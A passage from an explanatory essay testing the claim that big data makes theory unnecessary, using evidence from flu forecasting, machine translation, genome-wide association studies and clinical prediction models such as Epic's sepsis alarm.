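An even simpler method was more accurate than Google's system over its whole run. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the rule that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. With the CDC's first-released figures instead of the final ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

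Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule to psychological theory, which holds that people in changing situations rely on their most recent experience. But the rule works because flu in one week resembles flu the week before, which is also a correlation and doesn't explain how infection spreads. A correlation based on less data, better measured, therefore outperformed Google Flu Trends. Its failure is much stronger evidence against the belief that more data makes up for poor measurement than against prediction without theory.

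Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, objected that the test covered only one data series, produced no probabilities and left out models of how flu spreads. These objections are fair, and a rule that always forecasts no change also cannot warn a hospital of a coming peak.

### How flu forecasting works now

The CDC has coordinated a yearly flu forecasting exercise called FluSight since 2013. Teams now forecast hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu for the current week and the next three. The one-data-point rule has, in effect, become the official baseline. In the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline's central forecast was last week's figure, with a range around it. The CDC's own forecast is an ensemble, the median of the teams' forecasts.

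In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored this ensemble over three seasons with a measure that penalises misses and needlessly wide ranges. In 2024–25, when about 30 teams took part, the baseline's national error score was 1.78 times the ensemble's. So forecasters can beat the baseline rule that beat Google, at least when they have to look further ahead and state their uncertainty.

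FluSight also allows a direct comparison between theory and correlation, because the teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Some of their models are mechanistic, like the epidemic equation described earlier, while others are purely statistical or use machine learning. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type was consistently best over ten seasons. Statistical models generally did better than the other two types up to 2020, while the teams were forecasting doctor visits, but there has been no consistent difference since the target became hospital admissions. The CDC's ensemble was among the best every year.

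Some of the newer entries are hard to assign to either side. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, a neural network trained partly on simulated epidemics, so theory supplied some of its data. By average error it came 24th of 27 models in 2023–24 and first of 36 the next season. One winter's ranking is therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), researchers at Google had a language model write and improve forecasting programs for COVID-19. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, the resulting forecasts had an error score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble. During the 2025–26 season a similar system produced live forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus, and its combined forecasts matched or beat the CDC's.

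Flu forecasts are still less reliable when admissions change suddenly. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, the CDC combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, including Google. It noted that accuracy had fallen that season whenever admissions changed quickly. Its forecast for the last week of February ranged from 4,100 to 24,000 admissions.

### Translation without a grammar

Early translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote by hand. Around 1990 researchers at IBM dropped the rules and worked from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence $f$, their program looked for the English sentence $e$ with the largest value of

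$$P(e) \times P(f \mid e).$$

$P(e)$ is the probability of $e$ as a piece of English, estimated from English text. $P(f \mid e)$ is the probability of $f$ as a French version of $e$, estimated from the paired sentences. By Bayes' rule, the English sentence that maximises the product of these two probabilities is the most probable one given the French.

Later systems, including the one Google launched in 2006, counted short phrases as well as single words. Suppose "strong tea" appears 100 times in the English half of the paired documents and the French half has "thé fort" in 80 of those places. The system then records a probability of 0.8 for that pairing, without any rule about adjective order in French.

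Anderson was right that Google's software translated without being given a grammar. But it did have a model, since its designers had to assume that sentences divide into phrases that can be translated more or less separately. His remark about Klingon and Farsi also depended on having equal data, which most language pairs lack.

Engineers have since removed much of the remaining structure. In 2016 Google began to replace its phrase tables with a neural network that processes whole sentences. Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google reported that human raters found an average of 60 percent fewer errors on simple, isolated sentences. A year later other Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design they first tested on translation. Large language models now use it. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and they can translate even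 though only a small part of that writing is translated documents. In 2024 Google used one to add 110 languages to Google Translate.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that gives the best public record of progress in the field. Its 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". In 2024 general-purpose language models ranked at or near the top in most of the contest's 11 language pairs, and the organisers' subtitle was "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet". By 2025 the organisers had concluded that it was "time to stop evaluating on easy test sets" and chose harder texts because the old ones no longer separated the best systems.

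Automatic scores for machine translation still need human checking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked systems using automatic measures, but warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a scoring program to pick one. Such a system can score well without translating as well as its score suggests, so the official ranking relied on human judges.

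Translation systems could learn from a huge stock of worked examples, the advantage Halevy and colleagues had pointed to. Google Flu Trends had 50 million search terms to choose from but only 1,152 data points to fit them to. Vocabulary and grammar also change more slowly than search habits, and developers can retrain a translation system on recent text. Users can often spot a garbled sentence, although those who cannot read the original will miss a mistake in a fluent one.

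### Chomsky, Norvig and the meaning of success

The success of systems like these started an argument about whether people could learn anything about language from them. Noam Chomsky, the linguist best known for arguing that people are born with much of the structure of grammar, raised the question at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011. He said that researchers who built statistical models of language had adopted a notion of success that was new in science, "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared them to someone who simulates the dance of a bee returning to the hive without asking why the bee dances.

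Norvig replied the same year in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he held that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model has captured something real. He also disputed one of Chomsky's most famous examples. In 1957 Chomsky had observed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. He argued that a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English, even though any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. Norvig cited a model that Fernando Pereira had fitted to newspaper text in 2000, which grouped words by the words around them. It rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

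Norvig also argued that some facts about language are matters of degree. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition class Spanish as a language that lets speakers drop subject pronouns and English as one that does not. But English speakers regularly drop them, in remarks like "Can't complain", and a probability describes this better than a yes-or-no classification.

Norvig's examples refuted the claim that statistics could not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They did not meet Chomsky's main demand, because a table of probabilities doesn't explain why human languages share some patterns and lack others, or how children learn a language from so little speech. Norvig thought that language might simply be complicated and probabilistic, in which case a large statistical model would be the right kind of account. Better translations could not settle the dispute, because the two men disagreed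 about what an explanation of language would look like.

Language models restarted the dispute in 2023. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* that such programs would learn languages impossible for humans as easily as human ones. If so, their success with English is not evidence of what is special in human language. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, answered in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the models had learned grammar without the inborn principles that Chomsky's followers thought necessary. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that children learn from several orders of magnitude less language, and that people must be able to interpret a scientific theory. They compared language models to aeroplanes, from which biologists learn little about how birds fly.

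Researchers have since tested parts of this. In the BabyLM contest of 2023, entrants trained models on at most 100 million words, a limit chosen to be closer to what a child hears, and the winners outscored some models trained on trillions of words. This weakens the objection about quantity, although written text differs from what a toddler hears. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages by training small models on altered versions of English. In one version, a verb's ending appears a fixed number of words after the verb, a counting rule that no known human language uses. The models learned all the altered versions less well than English. In 2025, however, Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the method with more languages and more alterations, and in most cases the models learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. The evidence does not yet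 favour either side, and both studies used small models.

### Finding out why a system works

Years of public use are a harder test than any held-out sample. Google Flu Trends passed its held-out test but failed in the first unusual season that followed, while translation systems have coped with whatever their users typed since 2006. But we learn little from use about why a system works. When Google replaced phrase counting with a neural network, a very different mechanism, users could observe only that the sentences got better. Companies also close the systems that fail, so the ones still running have a higher success rate than everything people tried.

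Finding the reasons takes experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar book for Kalamang, a word list and some example sentences, and the models could then translate it to some extent. Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences, and found that nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. The book's theory of the language had therefore done little to make up for the missing data in translation. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as labelling the grammatical role of each part of a word.

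## Genetics: scanning the whole genome against testing favoured genes

Geneticists have looked for the causes of diseases in two ways. Some tested only a few genes that seemed likely to matter. Others compared people across the whole genome, their complete DNA, without choosing genes in advance. Because both groups studied the same diseases, their results give a fairly direct test of the search claim.

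### Hypotheses first or data first

In 2010, ten years after the first draft of the human genome, *Nature* published two opposing essays by cancer researchers on this choice. Robert Weinberg, who wrote a standard textbook on the biology of cancer, argued that hypotheses should come first. He granted that his students could collect some kinds of data 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than he could 40 years earlier. But he thought sequencing tumours had been very expensive and had produced only modest results, including a few new cancer genes. He asked whether one large project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones that each tested an idea. He also feared that bright young people would leave a field where small laboratories could not get funding.

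Todd Golub argued for putting data first. In *Hypotheses or data first*, Cottenie quotes his remark that without comprehensive cancer data "it will be difficult to distinguish signal from noise". Cottenie objects that anyone who speaks of a signal already has a hypothesis, and concludes that useful data-driven research does not exist. That goes too far, because a researcher can expect some genes to mutate more often than they would by chance without having any idea which ones.

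Sequencing of brain tumours and leukaemias showed that the gene IDH1 was often mutated. Weinberg counted this finding as modest, but it turned out to be important. IDH1 encodes an enzyme used in metabolism, the chemical reactions that supply cells with energy and materials. *The value of cancer genomics* (2010), a blog reply to Weinberg, noted that the mutated enzyme seemed to make unusual substances that favour cancer. US regulators approved a drug against the mutated form of a closely related enzyme, IDH2, in 2017, and one against mutated IDH1 in 2018. Sequencing provided the lead, but researchers needed ordinary experiments to work out the mechanism.

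The largest American data-first project, the Cancer Genome Atlas, relied on prior ideas more than that label implies. It began in 2006 with a $100 million pilot grant, and by 2016 it had covered 33 kinds of cancer and more than 11,000 samples. According to the philosopher Anya Plutynski's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, its first study, of one type of brain tumour, sequenced only about 600 genes that researchers had picked. The planners expected the important mutations to stand out more clearly as samples accumulated, but the list of apparent cancer genes grew instead. A standard analysis of 178 lung tumours identified 450 such genes.

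Many of these were false leads. The gene for titin, the largest human protein, showed up in many cancers because longer genes collect more mutations by chance. Analysts got more believable lists once they corrected for gene size and differences in mutation rates. Plutynski cites an estimate that the false-positive rate in the original papers may have been as high as 40 percent.

### How a genome-wide scan works

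In a genome-wide association study, researchers test up to millions of DNA variants for a link with a trait, without choosing genes in advance. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, usually by a single chemical letter. Each person has two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent. For a disease, researchers compare how common each version of a variant is among people who have the disease (cases) and people who do not (controls). For a trait like height, they check whether people with more copies of one version are taller on average.

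An early British scan gives an idea of the usual size of the differences. *Child Development and Molecular Genetics* reports that its strongest link with bipolar disorder was a version that made up 47 percent of the copies in cases and 43 percent in controls. Suppose researchers see this difference among 5,000 cases and 5,000 controls, which gives 10,000 copies in each group. Dividing the difference by its typical size under pure chance gives

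$$z = \frac{0.47-0.43}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)}} \approx 5.7.$$

Chance produces a value this far from zero about 13 times in a billion. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, the same difference would give a $z$ of only about 2.5, which chance produces about 11 times in a thousand. That result would be publishable in many fields, where the usual cut-off is 5 percent, but a scan of a million unrelated variants would produce about 11,000 such results by chance.

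Geneticists therefore divide the 5 percent by the number of independent tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}.$$

With this threshold, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole scan is at most about 5 percent. The figure of a million arises because parents pass on DNA in long blocks. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so the common variants in people of European descent amount to roughly a million independent tests. Researchers can also measure fewer variants, because one can stand in for its neighbours. For the same reason, a scan identifies a stretch of DNA but seldom the letter responsible. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* calls it a "rare exception" when researchers show that the flagged variant itself has an effect.

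Confounding is the other danger. If a variant happens to be more common in a poorer region, it will correlate with everything that poverty affects. Researchers reduce this problem by adjusting for ancestry, which they infer from the rest of each person's DNA.

### The favoured genes for depression

Before genome-wide scans became affordable, depression researchers tested candidate genes, chosen for what they were thought to do. The favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for the protein that returns serotonin to nerve cells and that common antidepressants act on. Early studies linked one version of the gene to depression, but later ones often failed to repeat the result. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed an explanation, reporting that this version raised the risk of depression mainly in people who had lived through stressful events. Their paper received more than 8,000 citations in the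 next 15 years.

Most studies of this type used small samples. A review of 103 studies of the combined effects of genes and environments, published from 2000 to 2009, found a median of 345 participants. Results were positive in 96 percent of first-time studies and 27 percent of attempts to repeat them.

In 2019 a team tested the 18 most-studied genes against eight measures of depression, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using a plan it had registered in advance. As a group, these genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes did. One of them, DRD2, had a link with depression in one large data set but not in the other. The team also tested the most-studied variant in each of 16 genes, alone and in combination with childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty. One variant passed a lenient threshold on its own, but its effect was so small that a study would need over 100,000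 people to detect it reliably. No variant passed in combination with hardship.

Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to find such effects. The team simulated this and found that its data would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for small studies to detect, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the records of trauma had been assigned at random. The same data clearly showed the effect of a known cause, childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about 66 percent.

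The team also tested the rival method by taking the 16 strongest results from a genome-wide scan for depression and looking for them in a separate sample. Three passed the same threshold, within the range of two to seven that the team had expected because the effects were so small. Even the strongest variant in the scan multiplied the odds of depression by just 1.044, so each finding is almost no use for predicting any one person's risk.

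This clearly supports the search claim, though the scans succeeded partly because of their sample size. They used hundreds of thousands of people and a very strict threshold, and a scan of 345 people would have failed too. Testing candidate genes has also worked when researchers understood the mechanism well. In 1996, soon after learning that HIV usually enters cells through a protein called CCR5, researchers checked its gene and found that people with two broken copies were highly resistant to infection. The idea that serotonin is involved in depression was much vaguer and gave little reason to prefer one gene over hundreds of others.

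### Missing heritability

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and non-identical twins share half on average. Let $h^2$ be the heritability and $c^2$ the share of the differences due to the environment that twins have in common. The correlations between twins are then

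$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{non-identical}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{non-identical}})$. If the correlations for height are 0.9 and 0.5, the heritability is 0.8.

The first scans explained very little of this. Three studies of height, covering more than 50,000 people in total, found 54 places in the genome that together accounted for about 5 percent of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. Biologists had no prior reason to suspect the genes at many of these places. In 2009 Teri Manolio and colleagues described this gap, which became known as the missing heritability, for height and several diseases. Larger samples at first helped only a little. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that a study of more than 180,000 people raised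 the count to 180 places, which explained just over 10 percent.

A theory from 1918 offered an explanation. The statistician Ronald Fisher had shown that if a great many genes each have a small effect, their sum gives the smooth range of heights that we see, and relatives resemble one another in proportion to the DNA they share. Suppose that 10,000 variants, each with two equally common versions, are responsible for 80 percent of the variation in height. Heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so the variance is 49. A variant that adds $a$ centimetres per copy contributes $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times a^2 = a^2/2$, so

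$$10{,}000 \times \frac{a^2}{2} = 0.8 \times 49, \qquad a \approx 0.09 \text{ centimetres}.$$

Each copy of such a variant adds less than a millimetre. A scan needs about 370,000 people to have an even chance of detecting one at the threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

Fisher's model also gave geneticists a way to measure the combined effect of variants too weak to find one by one. They take people who are not relatives and calculate how similar each pair's DNA is. With $x_{ij}$ as the number of copies of version $j$ that person $i$ carries, $p_j$ as how common that version is and $M$ as the number of variants, the similarity of persons $i$ and $k$ is

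$$A_{ik} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{(x_{ij}-2p_j)(x_{kj}-2p_j)}{2p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

Researchers can estimate the heritability of height by measuring how much closer in height strangers are when they share slightly more DNA. By 2010 they had used this method to show that common variants together explain 40 to 50 percent of the variation in height, which implied that large enough scans would find most of the missing variants.

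*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants. In people of European ancestry who had not taken part in the scan, these variants explained 40 percent of the variation in height, close to the most that common variants could explain.

Rare variants accounted for much of the heritability that was still unexplained. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, published online in November 2025, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million variants and 34 traits, using the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. On average, the variants captured about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same study. Common variants contributed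 68 percentage points and rare variants (those with a version found in fewer than 1 in 100 copies of the genome) contributed 20. A gap remained for height, with heritability estimated at 0.709 from DNA and 0.882 from relatives.

The 20 points for rare variants may be too high, because the team chose only traits for which it could detect an effect of rare variants. The study also did not trace most of the heritability to individual variants. Averaged over the traits, the variants it identified explained only 31 percent of the heritability from common variants and 11 percent of the heritability from rare ones.

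### Were the family estimates too high?

The gap could also shrink if the estimates from families were too high. The twin calculation assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of non-identical twins. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this raises their correlation by 0.05, the calculation overestimates heritability by 0.10.

In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that this kind of error explains most of the gap. He compares three newer methods, each applied to a different data set. The first compares children with what we would expect from their parents' DNA, and the second tests whether siblings who happen to share more DNA are also more alike. Both rely on the randomness with which parents pass on DNA. The third is the method Wainschtein and colleagues used on strangers. All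 three give an average heritability of about 30 percent, while methods that compare relatives give about 41 percent and twin studies give 50 to 60 percent.

Gusev's averages hide large differences between traits. For body mass index, the sibling method gives 39 to 55 percent, while the other two newer methods give 29 to 34 percent. Studies also mostly applied the three methods to different traits, so some of the agreement may be luck. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, had warned that sequencing more people would not remove problems of method, and the data on schooling and intelligence scores support him. The DNA-based heritability of these two traits in the UK Biobank was between 48 and 61 percent before any correction for ancestry and birthplace. The corrections included sorting people into 100 clusters by place of birth, though nobody knows whether 100 is enough.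 They lowered the estimates for schooling and intelligence scores to between 32 and 34 percent but hardly changed the estimate for height.

Some of the missing heritability was therefore in variants that early scans could not detect, and some of it probably never existed. The 88 percent figure also depends on this dispute, because the family-based estimates that Wainschtein and colleagues used for comparison average about a third across the 34 traits, well below the usual estimates from twins.

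### What the scans did not deliver

The variants that Yengo and colleagues found lie in 7,209 segments that cover about 21 percent of the genome. These segments contain more genes already known to affect growth than expected by chance, which is evidence that the associations reflect real biology. But Yengo and colleagues left the question of which genes and variants cause the differences in height to future work. They found that identifying broad biological processes takes smaller samples than identifying specific genes.

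A genetic variant may not act on the gene nearest to it. In 2007 scans linked variants inside a gene called FTO to obesity, and many laboratories began to study FTO. In 2014 Scott Smemo and colleagues reported that this stretch of DNA makes contact with another gene, IRX3, about half a million letters away, and that mice without IRX3 were leaner. Experiments like these take years. Blekhman writes in *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* that current AI models can score every variant in the human genome in hours, but testing those scores is still slow.

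Scans have also produced scores that predict a trait by adding up the effects of many variants. In 2009 Yurii Aulchenko and colleagues found that the average height of a person's parents, which Francis Galton used as a predictor in the 19th century, explained 40 percent of the variation in height. The 54 places in the genome then linked to height explained 4 to 6 percent. The best DNA score predicts height about as well as Galton's method, but it required a scan of 5.4 million people. Its advantage is that DNA can be read at birth and when the parents are unknown.

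The score also works much less well in people of other ancestries, where the 12,111 variants explain only 10 to 20 percent of the variation in height. If the standard deviation is 7 centimetres, that is also the typical error from guessing the average for everyone. A score that explains 40 percent of the variation reduces the error to 5.4 centimetres, and one that explains 10 percent reduces it only to 6.6. Yengo and colleagues found that the variants have similar effects in all groups, and attributed the loss mainly to differences in the blocks of inherited DNA and in how common the variants are. A measured variant that helps predict a nearby causal variant in Europe may not do so in Africa. About three quarters of the people in their scan had mostly European ancestry, so using the score in other groups involves a distribution shift, which should affect a score based on the causal variants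 less.

Scans have been more useful to drug makers. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated that drug programmes whose target had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to go from the first human trials to approval. The figure includes evidence from rare inherited disorders as well as from scans, and companies may choose targets with genetic support partly because biologists already understand them well. Still, the odds of success rose with confidence about which gene was responsible, so a correlation with a stretch of DNA was most useful once someone had worked out its cause.

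### The theory inside the method

Scans need no hypotheses about particular genes, but they depend heavily on the theory of inheritance. The threshold and the use of stand-in variants come from the way people inherit DNA in blocks, and the estimates from unrelated people use Fisher's model. The theory also explains why a correlation in genetics is better evidence of a cause than most correlations are. Each child gets one of a parent's two copies at random, and later illness, diet or income does not change the inherited DNA, so a link between a variant and a disease can't be the result of any of these altering the variant. Ancestry and family environment can still confound the link. The scans work because of this random inheritance, which Gregor Mendel described, although Anderson thought that biology was leaving Mendel's account of inheritance behind.

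Anderson's main example from biology was Craig Venter's sequencing of ocean life. In 2004 Venter and colleagues reported on the microbes in seawater from the Sargasso Sea, near Bermuda. They filtered the water, broke up all the DNA together and read the fragments, without growing any of the organisms or deciding which ones to look for. They estimated that the DNA came from at least 1,800 species, and they found more than 1.2 million genes new to science. This result strongly supports the search claim.

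Fernando Pereira of Google replied in the June 2008 post *The End of Theory* that the methods Anderson admired in biology "all depend on statistical models of the genome and of evolutionary relationships". In the Sargasso study, for example, a computer had to work out which fragments belonged together by finding overlaps. If the four DNA letters came in random order, the chance that the last 40 letters of one fragment matched the first 40 of another would be 1 in $4^{40}$, or about one in a trillion trillion, so any such match would show that the fragments were neighbours. But real genomes contain long repeats, and related species have nearly identical genes, so programs need assumptions about both. The sequences also do not come labelled with species, so Venter's team estimated the number of species from how similar the sequences were. This makes sense only because species diverge from common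 ancestors.

Pereira's reply refutes the claim that data replaced theory in this example, but the theory he describes is very general. It did not predict which organisms Venter would find, and a team testing hypotheses about known microbes would have missed most of what he found. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Chris Anderson* (2008), agreed with Pereira and added that particle physics, which already handled petabytes of data, suggested that theory matters more as data grow. He allowed that biology might be different.

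The genome studies since then mostly support Shalizi. With 347,630 genomes, Wainschtein and colleagues could measure heritability precisely enough to reveal small errors in their assumptions. One method put the heritability of height at 0.862 and another put it at 0.709. The theory of inheritance explains the difference, because tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which affects the two methods differently. Correcting for this lowered the 0.862 estimate to 0.702.

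## Medicine: patient records checked against randomised trials

Doctors choose who gets a drug, partly by how ill the patient is, and patients choose whether to take it, whereas chance decides which genes a child inherits. Researchers therefore rely on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. Trials are slow and expensive, while insurers and hospitals already hold records on many millions of patients. Several forecasters expected those records to transform medicine.

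### What became of the forecasts

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger described a Canadian project that collected more than 1,000 readings a second from premature babies to spot infections before symptoms appeared. They argued that when a newborn is at risk, knowing that trouble is likely can matter far more than knowing why. A related method had already been tested in a randomised trial of 3,003 very small babies, which Randall Moorman and colleagues reported in 2011. For half of the babies, doctors could see a risk score computed from the heartbeat. In that half 8.1 percent died, against 10.2 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25, so the trial gives moderate support to the claim about prediction.

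Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's other hospital example was weaker. Microsoft researchers had found that patients in Washington whose first complaint included a word such as "depression" were more likely to return within a month. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger suggested that mental health care after discharge might reduce these returns, which is a causal claim that needs its own test. A programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows why. Its staff gave intensive help to patients with many hospital stays, and their admissions then fell steeply, but people chosen at their worst moment tend to improve anyway. In 2020 Amy Finkelstein and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 800 such patients. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of those who got the help were back in hospital, compared with 61.7 percent of those who did not.

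Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems. In Khosla Ventures' *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, a January 2012 essay, he expected that within 10 to 15 years a phone would give him an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's. That August he told a conference that machines could replace 80 percent of doctors, according to Liu (2012), a doctor who was there. In *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, he wrote instead that technology would "eventually" replace 80 percent of doctors' work, and that physicians would not disappear. In *20 Percent Doctor Included*, his slides for a 2019 talk, he predicted that within 15 to 25 years data science would do more for medicine than all the biological sciences combined.

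The forecast about accuracy has held up better than its critics expected. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors and to the language model GPT-4, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using their normal reference works. In 2025, however, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that language models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of test cases, but members of the public who consulted the same models did so in under 35 percent. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study.

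The forecast about doctors' work has not come true so far. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reported that 81 percent of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* put the 2026 figure at 72 percent. Much of that use is for writing and summarising notes. Khosla also expected the accuracy to come from petabytes of patient data, including complete genomes. Language models acquired it mostly from text, including textbooks and papers that explain how diseases work, so their success is poor evidence that medicine can do without theory.

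Khosla's essay cited IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. With Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, IBM turned it into Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The documents largely attributed these to training on a small number of "synthetic" cases, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. The hospital replied that the bad advice came up in testing and never reached patients, and that it had used real patients' data before IBM moved to synthetic cases (Advisory Board, 2018). IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business in 2022. Watson for Oncology was hardly a test of big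 data, although its failure is sometimes taken as a defeat for the idea, because it learned from a few invented cases and the opinions of one hospital's doctors.

The US government made the fourth forecast in January 2015, when President Barack Obama announced a $215 million Precision Medicine Initiative to fit treatments to each patient's genes, surroundings and habits. Its main study, later named All of Us, aimed to recruit a million or more volunteers. The study opened nationally in 2018 and by 2025 had more than 800,000 participants and had released over 400,000 genomes, though its yearly budget had fallen to well under half of the 2023 figure. Treatment has changed more slowly. Alyson Haslam and colleagues estimated that in 2020 about 14 percent of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug aimed at a mutation in their tumour, up from 5 percent in 2006, and that about 7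 percent would respond, up from 3 percent. Most of those drugs came from research into how particular mutations drive cancer. Genetic risk scores still work better for some ancestries than for others.

### An alarm that picked up doctors' suspicions

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of American patients, sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

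Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

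Much of the gap came from the definition of when sepsis began. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question.

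The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported a later study of the problem, using 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, 62 percent when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers concluded that the scores probably reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered. Testing the model on ordinary held-out records would not reveal this, because those records contain the same orders. Finding it took someone who knew how a hospital works and could ask what information was available to the model at each point in a patient's stay.

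Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. These figures judge the model on each visit as a whole. When the team scored every prediction separately, the AUC over the stay was 0.72 to 0.83, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. At Michigan the test also excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases, because the patients met the criteria in their first hour, before the blood count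 that the model needs. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

An alarm with mediocre predictions can still be useful if it prompts a pharmacist to act. In 2022 Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in Cleveland reported a randomised trial of an earlier Epic alarm with about 600 emergency patients. Those whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alarm got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Scoring the alarm against past records could not have shown these benefits.

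### Why a useless drug can look deadly

Suppose a drug has no effect at all, and doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. Of the people who take it, 80 percent are severe cases, compared with 20 percent of those who do not. Severe cases die 30 percent of the time and mild ones 5 percent, whatever anyone prescribes. The death rates are then

$$\text{treated: } 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.25, \qquad \text{untreated: } 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10.$$

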